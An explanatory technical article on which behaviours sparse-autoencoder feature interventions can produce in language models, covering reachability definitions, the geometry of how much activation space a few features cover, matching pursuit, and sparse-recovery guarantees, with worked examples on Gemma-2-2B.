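# Which Behaviors Can Sparse Feature Interventions Produce in Language Models?

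## What is a sparse feature intervention, and when is a behavior reachable?

A sparse feature intervention changes what a language model writes by altering a few features of the model's internal state while it runs. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to represent that state using only a few features from a very long list. Many features match something a person can name, such as a landmark or a type of programming error, and turning one up can make the model mention that landmark or report that error. Unlike fine-tuning, the intervention does not change the model's weights.

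Feature interventions belong to a wider family of methods, usually called activation steering, that add a vector to a model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using these methods, which are that they tend to need less data than fine-tuning and add little computation at run time. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) point out in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that steering works far better for some concepts than for others. When it fails, the cause may be a badly chosen vector or a limit on what any such vector can do. Telling these apart requires defining what it means for a behavior to be out of reach.

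### The residual stream and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer takes a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, so a change there can affect all later processing. The length of this vector is the model's width, *d*. The running example here is Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with a width of 2,304 and 26 layers (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

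If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, Gemma-2-2B would have room for 2,304 concepts at a given layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can get around this. They trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This is superposition: more features than dimensions, in directions that overlap. The overlap costs something, because an active feature makes its neighbors look slightly active too, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. High-dimensional spaces are much roomier than the plane, and the number of *almost* perpendicular directions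 grows exponentially with *d*. (Elhage and colleagues were careful about how far their toy networks resemble real ones.)

Steering also relies on concepts combining by addition in a model's activations. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a vision model, in which the vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball is close to the vector for a picture containing both. If concepts combine this way, adding a concept's direction to an activation is a reasonable way to introduce that concept.

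### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition. For an activation $x$ of length $d$, it computes a code $f(x)$ of length $m$, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, the smallest with $m = 2^{14} = 16{,}384$. Their $\sigma$ is JumpReLU, which sets an entry to zero if it falls below a learned positive threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the code has no negative entries. Training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty for each nonzero entry of the code.

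Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ of length one in the residual stream. A feature is one entry of the code together with its direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. The dictionary is overcomplete, with 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, or about seven per dimension, so its directions must overlap. The largest overlap between any two is the dictionary's mutual coherence, μ. The average number of active features per token is known as L0. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares SAEs of this width at layer 12, and their L0 ranges from 19 to 314, which is between 0.1% and 2% of the dictionary.

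The training objective does not measure meaning or behavior. Lieberum and colleagues therefore call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model itself uses. A dictionary may lack a direction for a concept or split the concept across several directions.

### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simplest intervention replaces $x$ with $x + a\,d_i$ for a chosen feature $i$ and strength $a$, usually at every token. The effects accumulate because later tokens attend to earlier ones. At the tenth steered token, the model uses nine earlier activations that the intervention has already shifted, and the intervention adds $a\,d_i$ again.

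The other standard operation is clamping, which fixes a feature's value at some number $c$. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe it in *Steering LLMs?*, the experimenter runs the encoder to get $f(x)$, computes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, sets entry $i$ of the code to $c$, decodes the result, and adds $e$ back. The last step matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. Without the correction, the model would lose that part at every token, whichever feature the experimenter meant to change.

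For example, let a dictionary in two dimensions have three directions, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and $d_3=(0,1)$, and no biases. Suppose the activation is $x=(2.1,\,0.9)$ and the encoder returns the code $(1.5,\,1,\,0)$. The decoder gives $\hat{x}=1.5\,d_1+1\,d_2=(2.1,\,0.8)$, so the error is $e=x-\hat{x}=(0,\,0.1)$.

- Adding $d_2$ at strength 4 gives $(2.1+2.4,\ 0.9+3.2)=(4.5,\,4.1)$.
- Clamping feature 2 to 4 gives the code $(1.5,\,4,\,0)$, which decodes to $(3.9,\,3.2)$. With the error restored, the result is $(3.9,\,3.3)$.

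The results differ because feature 2 was already at 1, so clamping moved it by only 3. In general, clamping with the error restored equals $x+(c-f_i(x))\,d_i$, which is addition with a strength that depends on the feature's current activation. The two operations give the same result when the feature was inactive. The example also shows interference, because clamping only feature 2 still raised the activation's component along $d_1$ from 2.1 to 3.9. A later layer that reads that direction will respond as though feature 1 had increased.

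### Defining a reachable behavior

"Can features make the model do this?" is too loose a question to have an answer. A behavioral target needs a set of prompts $Q$, a score $s$ for the model's outputs, a success threshold θ, and a permitted cost κ on some measure $C$ of damage to the model's other abilities. An intervention class $\mathcal{T}_{k,A}$ needs a stated kind of change, a budget of $k$ features and a maximum strength $A$. Write $M_T$ for the model with intervention $T$ in place. The target is reachable by the class if

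$$\exists\, T\in\mathcal{T}_{k,A}\ \text{ such that }\ \mathbb{E}_{q\in Q}\big[s(M_T(q))\big]\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ C(M_T)\le\kappa.$$

Calling the target unreachable therefore means claiming that *every* $T$ in the class fails, which is much stronger than saying that the interventions we tried failed. Unreachability in this sense also differs from the common situation where some $T$ clears the threshold θ but ruins the model, because a looser κ would then make the target reachable.

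Existing benchmarks often combine an intervention's intended effect and its side effects into one score. AxBench, a test of steering methods that Jørgensen and Hansen use, has a language model grade each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept, and takes the harmonic mean of the three grades. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a reply that repeats "baseball" two hundred times gets no credit for including the concept.

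Mentioning baseball is the easy target. Let $Q$ be a hundred everyday instructions unrelated to sport, let the score be 1 when the reply mentions baseball, set θ at 0.9, and allow the average fluency grade to drop by 0.2. One feature may well be enough. The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where clamping a transit-infrastructure feature to five times its maximum value made Claude mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model begin to identify itself as the bridge. A reply like that passes any test for mentioning the bridge but probably fails a test for answering the user's question, so the definition has to fix the intervention's strength and the allowed loss of quality along with the threshold.

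The hard target is for the model to solve half of a set $Q$ of GSM8K problems that it now gets wrong. Gemma-2-2B solves 24.3% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and 16.0% of the harder MATH benchmark. If the model samples its answers at random, it will solve some problems by luck on a second attempt, so $Q$ should contain only problems that it fails repeatedly. The scoring must also use problems that played no part in choosing the intervention, since a flexible enough intervention could store the answers.

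The hard target is hard because the correct output differs for every prompt. A push toward baseball is the same push whatever the instruction, but no single vector contains the answers to a thousand unrelated sums. If a few features are to help, they must set off a procedure that the weights already implement and that the model fails to use. That is possible in principle. Another experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* looks a little like it: clamping a "code error" feature to −5 times its maximum led Claude to rewrite a buggy function correctly. However, the bug was a misspelled variable name, which the model could presumably fix anyway, and the effect depended on the details of the prompt. (A negative value is also one that the encoder never produces.)

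### Classes of intervention, from least to most free

Reachability depends on the class of intervention, so the table compares the classes. The counts are for Gemma-2-2B at a single layer, except in the last row.

| Class | Activation after the change | What there is to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | $x + a\,d_i$ | 1 of 16,384 directions and a strength |
| $k$ fixed features | $x + \sum a_i d_i$, over $k$ features | for $k=3$, about 733 billion triples, with 3 strengths each |
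| Input-dependent features | the same sum, with features or strengths computed from $x$ | a rule from activations to strengths |
| Arbitrary fixed vector | $x + v$ | 2,304 numbers |
| Learned linear change | $x + Bx + v$ | up to 5.3 million numbers |
| New weights | whatever the retrained model computes | about 2.6 billion numbers |

Some of these classes contain others. For example, any sum of $k$ fixed features is itself a fixed vector, so if no vector reaches a target at that layer, no set of fixed features will reach it there either. But a vector that does reach the target may be far from any combination of three decoder directions. Input-dependent features and fixed vectors are separate classes, and neither contains the other. Input-dependent features can push different prompts in different directions, which a fixed vector cannot do, but they still cannot produce most vectors. Clamping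 is, strictly speaking, input-dependent, since its strength varies with $f_i(x)$. The last row includes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts each weight change to a low-rank matrix.

The table does not include prompting. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces. Possible prompts are countable, so they yield only countably many points in a continuous space, and a shifted point will almost never land exactly on another one. The theorem is about exact equality, but different activations can still lead to the same text, so a prompt may also produce a behavior that steering produces. This is why the definition above is based on outputs.

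### What control theory contributes

In control theory, the reachable set is the collection of outputs that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models, with prompts as the inputs. It used an optimizer to search for up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage from Wikitext, a dataset of encyclopedia text, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what comes next. The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the true next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely. Some of the least likely tokens became the top prediction with four added tokens or fewer.

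These percentages are lower bounds because they count only the prompts that the optimizer found. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the reachable set, in the form of a condition, computed from the weight matrices, that an output must meet to be reachable. This bound applies to a single self-attention head, not a whole model.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, took a statistical route that needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Their framework allows any kind of input, activation steering included, though their experiments use prompts. Sort the possible outputs into $N$ bins, draw inputs at random from a chosen distribution, and record which bins the outputs fall into. A bin that a random input hits with probability at least $p$ escapes one draw with probability at most $1-p$, and escapes all $n$ draws with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. The chance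 of missing any such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^n$. Keeping this below δ requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)},$$

and Cheng and colleagues also require $n\ge N$. With 100 bins and both $p$ and δ at 0.05, 149 draws are enough. In a check on the model Gemma3-4B, the formula called for 104 draws where about 40 would have done, so the bound is loose by a factor of 2.5 or so in that case.

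A system is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting state. This requirement is weaker in one way than the one on a fixed feature intervention, because controllability allows a different input for each starting prompt, whereas a fixed intervention must use the same vector for every prompt in $Q$.

### Why a failed search proves little

The *GenCtrl* guarantee covers only outputs that have probability at least $p$ under the chosen input distribution. To apply it to single features, one can draw a feature at random, run it at a set strength on all of the target's prompts, and record a pass or fail. With $N=2$ and $p=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 72 draws. If all 72 fail, one can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the features work, but in a dictionary of 16,384 features that could still be as many as 819. Being equally confident of finding a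 single working feature would take about 60,000 random draws, which is more work than testing every feature once.

The formality experiment in *GenCtrl* has the same gap. Cheng and colleagues asked three small chat models for stories at a requested level of formality and gave corrective feedback over five turns. None of the models was fully controllable without examples in the first prompt, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were when the prompt included five examples. Only the inputs changed between the two conditions, not the weights, and the team had checked by hand that some input could produce text at each extreme of formality. The finding of "not controllable" was therefore correct for the first set of inputs but would have been wrong as a claim about the models.

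AxBench found that SAE features steered worse than simple baselines, but much of that shortfall came from how people had picked features and strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen returned to the benchmark with publicly released Gemma Scope SAEs, labeled the features using human-tagged text, tuned the strength separately for each feature, and came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. Their result does not show that every concept has a good feature, because they filtered for features with a strong effect on outputs and then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels at a time.

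Proving a target unreachable takes either a theorem or an exhaustive search. For one feature, the search is feasible in a model as small as Gemma-2-2B. Testing 16,384 features at the 20 strengths that Jørgensen and Hansen tried takes 327,680 interventions, though this would not cover the strengths in between. For combinations of three fixed features at the same 20 strengths, the number rises to around six quadrillion.

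## How much of activation space can a few features cover?

Even an exhaustive search over combinations of features can only find the vectors that those combinations produce. We can work out how much of activation space these vectors cover without running the model, because the answer depends only on geometry. Let the target *v* be a vector that someone would like to add to an activation. The question is how close a weighted sum of *k* decoder directions can come to *v*.

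### A union of subspaces

With no limit on *k*, the 16,384 directions are more than enough. A dictionary has full rank if it contains 2,304 linearly independent directions, and weighted sums of those alone give every vector in the space exactly. The extra directions therefore matter only when *k* is limited.

With a budget of *k* features, each choice of features gives a *k*-dimensional subspace through the origin (here, the unmodified activation). The reachable changes are the union of these subspaces, one for each of the "*m* choose *k*" possible choices. In a three-dimensional space with five directions, for instance, choosing one feature at a time gives five lines, and choosing two gives at most ten planes. Any finite number of planes has zero volume, so a target picked at random will almost surely lie on none of them. The same holds in 2,304 dimensions for every *k* below 2,304, even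 though there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten features.

Zero volume rules out only exact matches, which steering rarely needs, so the more relevant measure is the set's volume when near misses also count. *Average performance of the sparsest approximation using a general dictionary* (2008) shows that, for small tolerances, the probability that a random vector has a *k*-term approximation within tolerance τ shrinks in proportion to $\tau^{d-k}$. Halving a tight tolerance for ten features therefore divides the probability by about $2^{2294}$. Steering could probably work with a loose tolerance, which requires a separate calculation.

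### When features can only be turned up

So far the strengths could be negative. If an intervention can only amplify features, each subspace shrinks to a cone, the set of sums with no negative strengths. The $2^k$ sign patterns of *k* independent directions divide the subspace into $2^k$ cones, and amplification reaches only one of them. Clamping an active feature to zero produces a negative change, but never one larger than the feature's current value.

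How much of the space amplification alone can reach depends on how the directions are arranged. In the small dictionary from the previous section, with $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and $d_3=(0,1)$, any two directions span the plane, but amplification alone reaches only the quarter of the plane between $d_1$ and $d_3$ and cannot move an activation left or down. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model of color with three directions 120 degrees apart, where amplifying two features at a time is enough to reach the whole plane.

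Disallowing negative strengths can make a specific target much harder to reach. In the extreme case of $v=-d_i$, one feature is enough if negative strengths are allowed, but the target may be unreachable otherwise. This matters in practice because *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that about half of the 100 largest feature projections of its steering vectors were negative.

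### The ceiling for a random direction

Suppose that *v* is a uniformly random direction of length one. How much of it can the best *k* features capture?

Start with a single *k*-dimensional subspace. The closest point to *v* in the subspace is its projection, and the squared length of the projection is the share of *v* that the subspace captures. (The square root of this share is the cosine of the angle between *v* and its best approximation.) To draw a random direction, one can draw *d* independent standard normal numbers $z_1,\dots,z_d$ and rescale the result to length one. No orientation is special, so the subspace may as well be the first *k* coordinates. The captured share is then

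$$S=\frac{z_1^2+\dots+z_k^2}{z_1^2+\dots+z_d^2}\ \sim\ \text{Beta}\!\left(\frac{k}{2},\,\frac{d-k}{2}\right),$$

with mean $k/d$. For ten features in 2,304 dimensions, the mean is 0.43% and the standard deviation is 0.19%, so ten features chosen without regard to *v* capture almost nothing.

Of course, nobody would choose them without regard to *v*. The best of 4 × 10³⁵ subspaces will do much better than a typical one, and the calculation has to allow for that. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, use a union bound: the probability that at least one subspace captures a share *t* is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Combined with a standard bound on the tail of the Beta distribution, this gives, for any *t* above $k/d$,

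$$P(\text{best share}\ge t)\ \le\ \binom{m}{k}\left(\frac{t}{k/d}\right)^{k/2}\left(\frac{1-t}{1-k/d}\right)^{(d-k)/2}.$$

The ceiling is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side equals 1. The bound is uninformative below this value, and the probability falls quickly above it.

For ten features, it is easiest to work in natural logarithms:

- The number of subspaces contributes $\ln\binom{16384}{10}\approx 81.9$.
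- At $t=0.085$, the middle factor contributes $5\ln(0.085/0.00434)\approx 14.9$.
- The last factor contributes $1147\ln(0.915/0.99566)\approx -96.9$.

These sum to about −0.1, so the ceiling is just under 8.5%. At $t=0.09$ the sum is −6.1, so the chance that the features capture 9% or more of a random direction is at most 0.2%.

| Features used | Possible choices | Average share for one choice | Ceiling on the best share | Cosine at the ceiling |
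|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 0.43% | 8.5% | 0.29 |
| 100 | about 10²⁶³ | 4.3% | 51% | 0.71 |

Using the exact Beta tail in place of the bound lowers the ceilings slightly, to 0.7%, 8.1% and 50.4%.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the directions are arranged, so the ceilings hold for *any* dictionary of this size. Even with random directions, the ten that align best with *v* capture about 6%, fairly close to the ceiling of 8.5% for ten features. For nearly perpendicular directions, the sign restriction divides the number of useful options by about $2^k$, which lowers that ceiling only slightly, to about 7.9%.

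Cosine is the relevant measure for steering. At a cosine of 0.29, the best available vector points 73 degrees away from the target *v*. Scaling it to push the activation one unit along *v* also pushes it 3.3 units in unwanted directions orthogonal to *v*. This unwanted push is about 10 units with one feature and about one unit with a hundred.

### Why a larger dictionary barely helps

An obvious remedy is to train a bigger SAE. When *m* is large, the number of choices grows like $m^k$, and keeping the bound at 1 then requires the *uncaptured* share to shrink roughly like

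$$1-t\ \propto\ m^{-2k/(d-k)}.$$

For ten features the exponent is −0.0087, so doubling the dictionary shrinks the uncaptured share by 0.6% of its current value. For one feature the share shrinks by 0.06%, and for a hundred by 6%. Making the dictionary 64 times larger, with 1,048,576 directions, raises the ceiling only to 1.4% for one feature, 11.9% for ten and 67% for a hundred. Fifteen features from the original dictionary have a slightly higher ceiling than ten from the enlarged one.

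The slow rate doesn't seem to come from the method of proof, even though a union bound can be loose. In *Sparse approximation based on a random overcomplete basis*, Nakanishi-Ohno, Obuchi and colleagues (2015) used methods from statistical physics to calculate the approximation error for the best choice of *k* directions from a random dictionary, and checked the calculation against numerical searches on small systems. The error falls with exactly this exponent as the dictionary grows.

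We can also reverse the calculation to find the dictionary size needed for a given accuracy. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that the number of directions per dimension must grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/k-1}$, up to less important factors, where ε is the length of the error relative to the target. Because the budget *k* is in the exponent, it affects the required size far more than ε does. Capturing half the squared length of a random direction would take more than 10³⁴⁴ directions with one feature, nearly 10³⁴ with ten, and about 14,000 with a hundred, which is fewer than the small Gemma Scope dictionary contains.

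The transition from failure to success is also sharp as the dictionary grows. Mulayoff and Michaeli simulated random targets in 1,600 dimensions, allowing 320 features and an error of 10% of the squared length. Their algorithm almost never succeeded below a critical dictionary size, and above it the success rate climbed steeply towards 100%.

Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, prove what looks like the opposite result, that every signal is essentially sparse in a good enough dictionary, but the dictionary's size must be exponential in the dimension. Any exponent above zero is enough in the limit, but the figures above show that this helps little at a fixed width of 2,304.

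### Directions that are not random

The 1% ceiling applies to targets that are unrelated to the dictionary, but steering targets are related to it. Training selects the dictionary's directions so that a few of them can reconstruct typical activations. If the direction for "formal tone" is a decoder direction, one feature captures 100% of it.

There is some evidence that concepts have their own directions. In the vision model from the earlier elephant example, Klindt and colleagues also found that taking the vector for a pink ball, subtracting the vector for a ball, and adding the vector for an elephant gave a vector close to that for a pink elephant. We would expect this if "pink" contributed roughly the same vector in both contexts. This is a local example in a vision model, so it is suggestive at best for language models.

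Shi, Li and colleagues' survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own directions. To the extent that it hasn't, the random calculation is a useful guide to how much of activation space a few of its features can cover.

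Rebuilding activations is also a different task from rebuilding a steering vector. Researchers often compute a steering vector by taking the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on another. Features that are equally active in both sets cancel, which leaves fewer features to account for. But each average mixes features from many tokens, and small differences in hundreds of features could add up to a substantial part of the vector.

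What counts, then, is whether a particular target is *compressible* in the dictionary, meaning that the error of its best *k*-term approximation falls quickly as *k* grows. One useful measure is the variation norm, the smallest total strength with which the dictionary can produce the target exactly:

$$\|v\|_{\mathcal D}=\min\Big\{\sum_i |a_i|\ :\ v=\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\}.$$

Klusowski and Siegel (2023) explain in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit* that some choice of *k* directions always brings the error down to $\|v\|_{\mathcal D}/\sqrt{k}$ or less. To see why, suppose we draw *k* directions at random from the exact sum with the smallest total strength, choosing each with probability proportional to its strength. We then give each draw its sign from the sum, scale it to the total strength, and average the results. This average equals $v$ in expectation, and its typical error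 shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, as sampling errors do. At least one set of *k* draws must have an error no larger than the typical error.

The dimension *d* does not appear in this guarantee. Suppose a target of length one has a variation norm of 2. Then there are 16 features that approximate it with an error of at most $2/\sqrt{16}=0.5$ and capture at least 75% of its squared length. This holds whether the model's width is 2,304 or a million, and even if the exact sum uses thousands of features.

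A random target usually has a large variation norm. For any target of length one, the norm is at least 1 divided by the largest cosine between the target and any dictionary direction. For a random target in the Gemma Scope dictionary, that cosine is almost always below 0.10, so the norm is at least 10. The guaranteed error bound is then at least $10/\sqrt{k}$, which exceeds 1, the error from using no features, until *k* reaches 100. Compressibility therefore varies between targets and has to be measured for each one.

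### Measuring compressibility with matching pursuit

Measuring it exactly would mean finding the best *k* features, and that problem is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. The usual substitute is matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993. It keeps track of a residual, the part of the target not yet explained, which at the start is the whole of *v*. At each step it

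1. computes the overlap (the dot product) of the residual with every direction in the dictionary,
2. picks the direction whose overlap is largest in absolute value, and
3. subtracts that direction, multiplied by its overlap, from the residual.

For example, take the target $v=(1,1)$ and the three-direction dictionary used above. The target is exactly $d_1+d_3$, so two features suffice.

| Step | Overlaps with $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ | Term picked | Residual left | Share captured |
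|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.4, 1 | $1.4\,d_2$ | (0.16, −0.12) | 98% |
| 2 | 0.16, 0, −0.12 | $0.16\,d_1$ | (0, −0.12) | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0, −0.096, −0.12 | $-0.12\,d_3$ | (0, 0) | 100% |

The algorithm first picks $d_2$, which lies between the other two features and is the best single choice, and then corrects for it. It ends up using three features, one with a negative coefficient, when two with positive coefficients would have been enough. This hardly matters for approximation, since the first step already captures 98% of the target.

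A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits the strengths of all the chosen directions after each pick. Here it would also choose $d_2$ and then $d_1$, but the refit gives $0.25\,d_1+1.25\,d_2$, which equals (1, 1) exactly. So two different pairs of features produce the same vector. This doesn't matter for steering, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which features are "really" in the vector, which is the subject of the next section.

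Each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the direction just picked. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that the error falls at every step as long as part of the residual lies in the span of the dictionary, and that it approaches zero if the dictionary is full-rank. Klusowski and Siegel prove that in the worst case the error of plain matching pursuit after $k$ steps shrinks only like $k^{-0.182}$, while the orthogonal variant achieves $k^{-1/2}$. At those rates, halving the error takes about 45 times as many steps for the plain version and 4 times as many for the orthogonal one. The worst case is a dictionary constructed to make convergence slow in an infinite-dimensional space, so the error may well fall faster with a real SAE, but there is little reason not to use the orthogonal version.

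In random dictionaries with two directions per dimension, Nakanishi-Ohno and colleagues found that the orthogonal version also fell short of the ideal choice of features, but it clearly beat the main alternative, which chooses features by penalizing their total strength. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies matching pursuit to language model activations, using a dictionary of stored activations.

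To test a steering vector, one would run orthogonal matching pursuit on it, record the share captured at each *k*, and do the same for random vectors of the same length. If ten features capture 60% of the steering vector, it is highly compressible, since ten features from any dictionary of this size can't capture much more than 8.5% of a typical random vector. A high share proves that a good sparse approximation exists, because the algorithm has found one.

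Failure is not conclusive, because a better set of features might exist that the greedy steps missed. Sometimes a short calculation can rule this out. Add up the *k* largest squared cosines between the target and the dictionary's directions, and call the total *q*. No *k* features can capture a share larger than

$$\frac{q}{1-(k-1)\mu},$$

where μ is the mutual coherence and the denominator must be positive. With $k=10$, $q=0.05$ and $\mu=0.05$, for example, the limit is 9.1%, whatever search one uses. Unfortunately, a single pair of nearly parallel directions anywhere in the dictionary pushes μ close to 1 and makes the limit useless, unless one first removes such duplicates from the dictionary and handles them separately. And even a firm limit applies only to copying this particular *v*, while a quite different vector might produce the same behavior.

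## What do sparse-recovery guarantees promise, and do they apply?

Two different pairs of features can produce the same vector, as in the matching-pursuit example, and sparse-recovery theory studies when this ambiguity goes away. A system with more unknowns than equations usually has infinitely many solutions. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the theory's two main questions: when such a system has only one sparsest solution, and whether an efficient algorithm can find it. Here the system is $x=Df$, where the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions, $x$ is an activation with the decoder's bias subtracted, and $f$ is the code.

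Klindt and colleagues use these theorems to explain how sparse coding could recover the features a network stores in superposition. Each theorem has conditions on the dictionary and on the number of active features, and we can work out how strict those conditions are for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active features, give the same activation. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and decodes to zero, so some set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. If the spark exceeds $2k$, no two such codes can give the same activation. The three-direction dictionary in the plane has spark 3, so codes are guaranteed to be unique only if they have at most one active feature.

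Computing the spark directly means searching through an enormous number of subsets. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that the mutual coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions, gives a usable lower bound. The proof is short. Suppose $s$ directions satisfy $\sum_i c_i d_i=0$, and let $c_1$ be the coefficient with the largest absolute value. Taking the dot product with $d_1$ gives

$$|c_1|=\Big|\sum_{i\ge 2}c_i\langle d_1,d_i\rangle\Big|\le (s-1)\,\mu\,|c_1|,$$

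so $s$ must be at least $1+1/\mu$. No smaller set is dependent, and a code with $k$ active features is therefore unique among codes that sparse whenever

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

An overcomplete dictionary can't make μ arbitrarily small. The eigenvalues of $D^\top D$ sum to $m$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least $m^2/d$. That sum of squares is also the total squared overlap between all the directions, each direction's overlap with itself included. Subtracting the $m$ self-overlaps and averaging over the remaining pairs gives the Welch bound:

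$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is 0.0193. In an ideal dictionary, every overlap has exactly this size, and the uniqueness guarantee covers up to 26 active features. The SAEs of this width at layer 12 average between 19 and 314 active features per token, so the guarantee would not cover most of that range even if their dictionaries were ideal. For random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.12, and the guarantee would cover only up to four features.

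A single pair of directions with cosine 0.5 lowers the guaranteed number of active features to one. The bound is this strict because μ depends only on the pair with the largest overlap. If every other overlap in the dictionary stayed at 0.0193, we could add up each direction's overlaps separately and show that codes with up to 13 active features were still unique.

Requiring strengths to be nonnegative, as SAEs usually do, also helps make codes unique. In the toy model of color from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart, so μ is 0.5 and the coherence guarantee covers only one active feature. Yet every vector in the plane has exactly one nonnegative code with at most two active features, so failing the coherence test doesn't show that codes are ambiguous. Ambiguity appears when three features can be active. For example, a salmon with red at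 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each has the same vector as a dark red with strength 1/3.

### Finding the code

A unique code is of little use if it takes too long to find. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gave a condition under which two practical algorithms succeed. One is orthogonal matching pursuit, the greedy method from the previous section. The other is basis pursuit, which chooses the code with the smallest total strength $\sum_i|f_i|$ among all those that reproduce $x$ exactly. This is a standard optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently, unlike finding the sparsest code.

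Tropp's condition uses the cumulative coherence $\mu_1(k)$, the largest total overlap that any one direction has with $k$ others, ignoring signs. Both algorithms find every code with $k$ active features if

$$\mu_1(k-1)+\mu_1(k)<1.$$

Orthogonal matching pursuit works under this condition because an active direction has the largest overlap with the residual at each step. The residual starts as a combination of the $k$ active directions, scaled here so that the largest coefficient is 1. The direction with that coefficient has an overlap of at least $1-\mu_1(k-1)$ with the residual, because the other active directions can cancel at most $\mu_1(k-1)$. An inactive direction has an overlap of at most $\mu_1(k)$. Under the condition, the first bound exceeds the second, so the algorithm picks an active direction. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of active directions, so the same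 argument applies at the next step, and the algorithm finds all of them in $k$ steps.

Since $\mu_1(k)$ is at most $k\mu$, the condition holds whenever $(2k-1)\mu<1$, which is the earlier threshold. It can also hold for much larger $k$. In an otherwise ideal dictionary, one pair with cosine 0.3 reduces the plain coherence guarantee from 26 features to 2, but Tropp's condition still covers 11.

All of these figures grow only like the square root of the width, because μ can't fall much below $1/\sqrt d$ when $m$ is much larger than $d$. To do better, one needs a property of larger sets of directions. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order $s$, with constant $\delta_s$, if

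$$(1-\delta_s)\,\|z\|^2\ \le\ \|Dz\|^2\ \le\ (1+\delta_s)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. In words, every set of $s$ directions behaves almost as if its members were perpendicular. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites the standard result that $\delta_{2k}<\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$ is enough for basis pursuit to recover every code with $k$ active features. Random dictionaries satisfy this with high probability when $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(m/k)$, so the permitted $k$ grows almost in proportion to the width.

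Klindt and colleagues plot the boundary without that constant, which suggests Gemma-2-2B could have around 750 features active at once. The constants in the proofs are much larger than 1, so the boundary describes scaling and doesn't guarantee that number for Gemma. Certifying that a trained dictionary has the property is NP-hard, as Mendoza-Smith (2026) notes in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, so one can't simply test for it.

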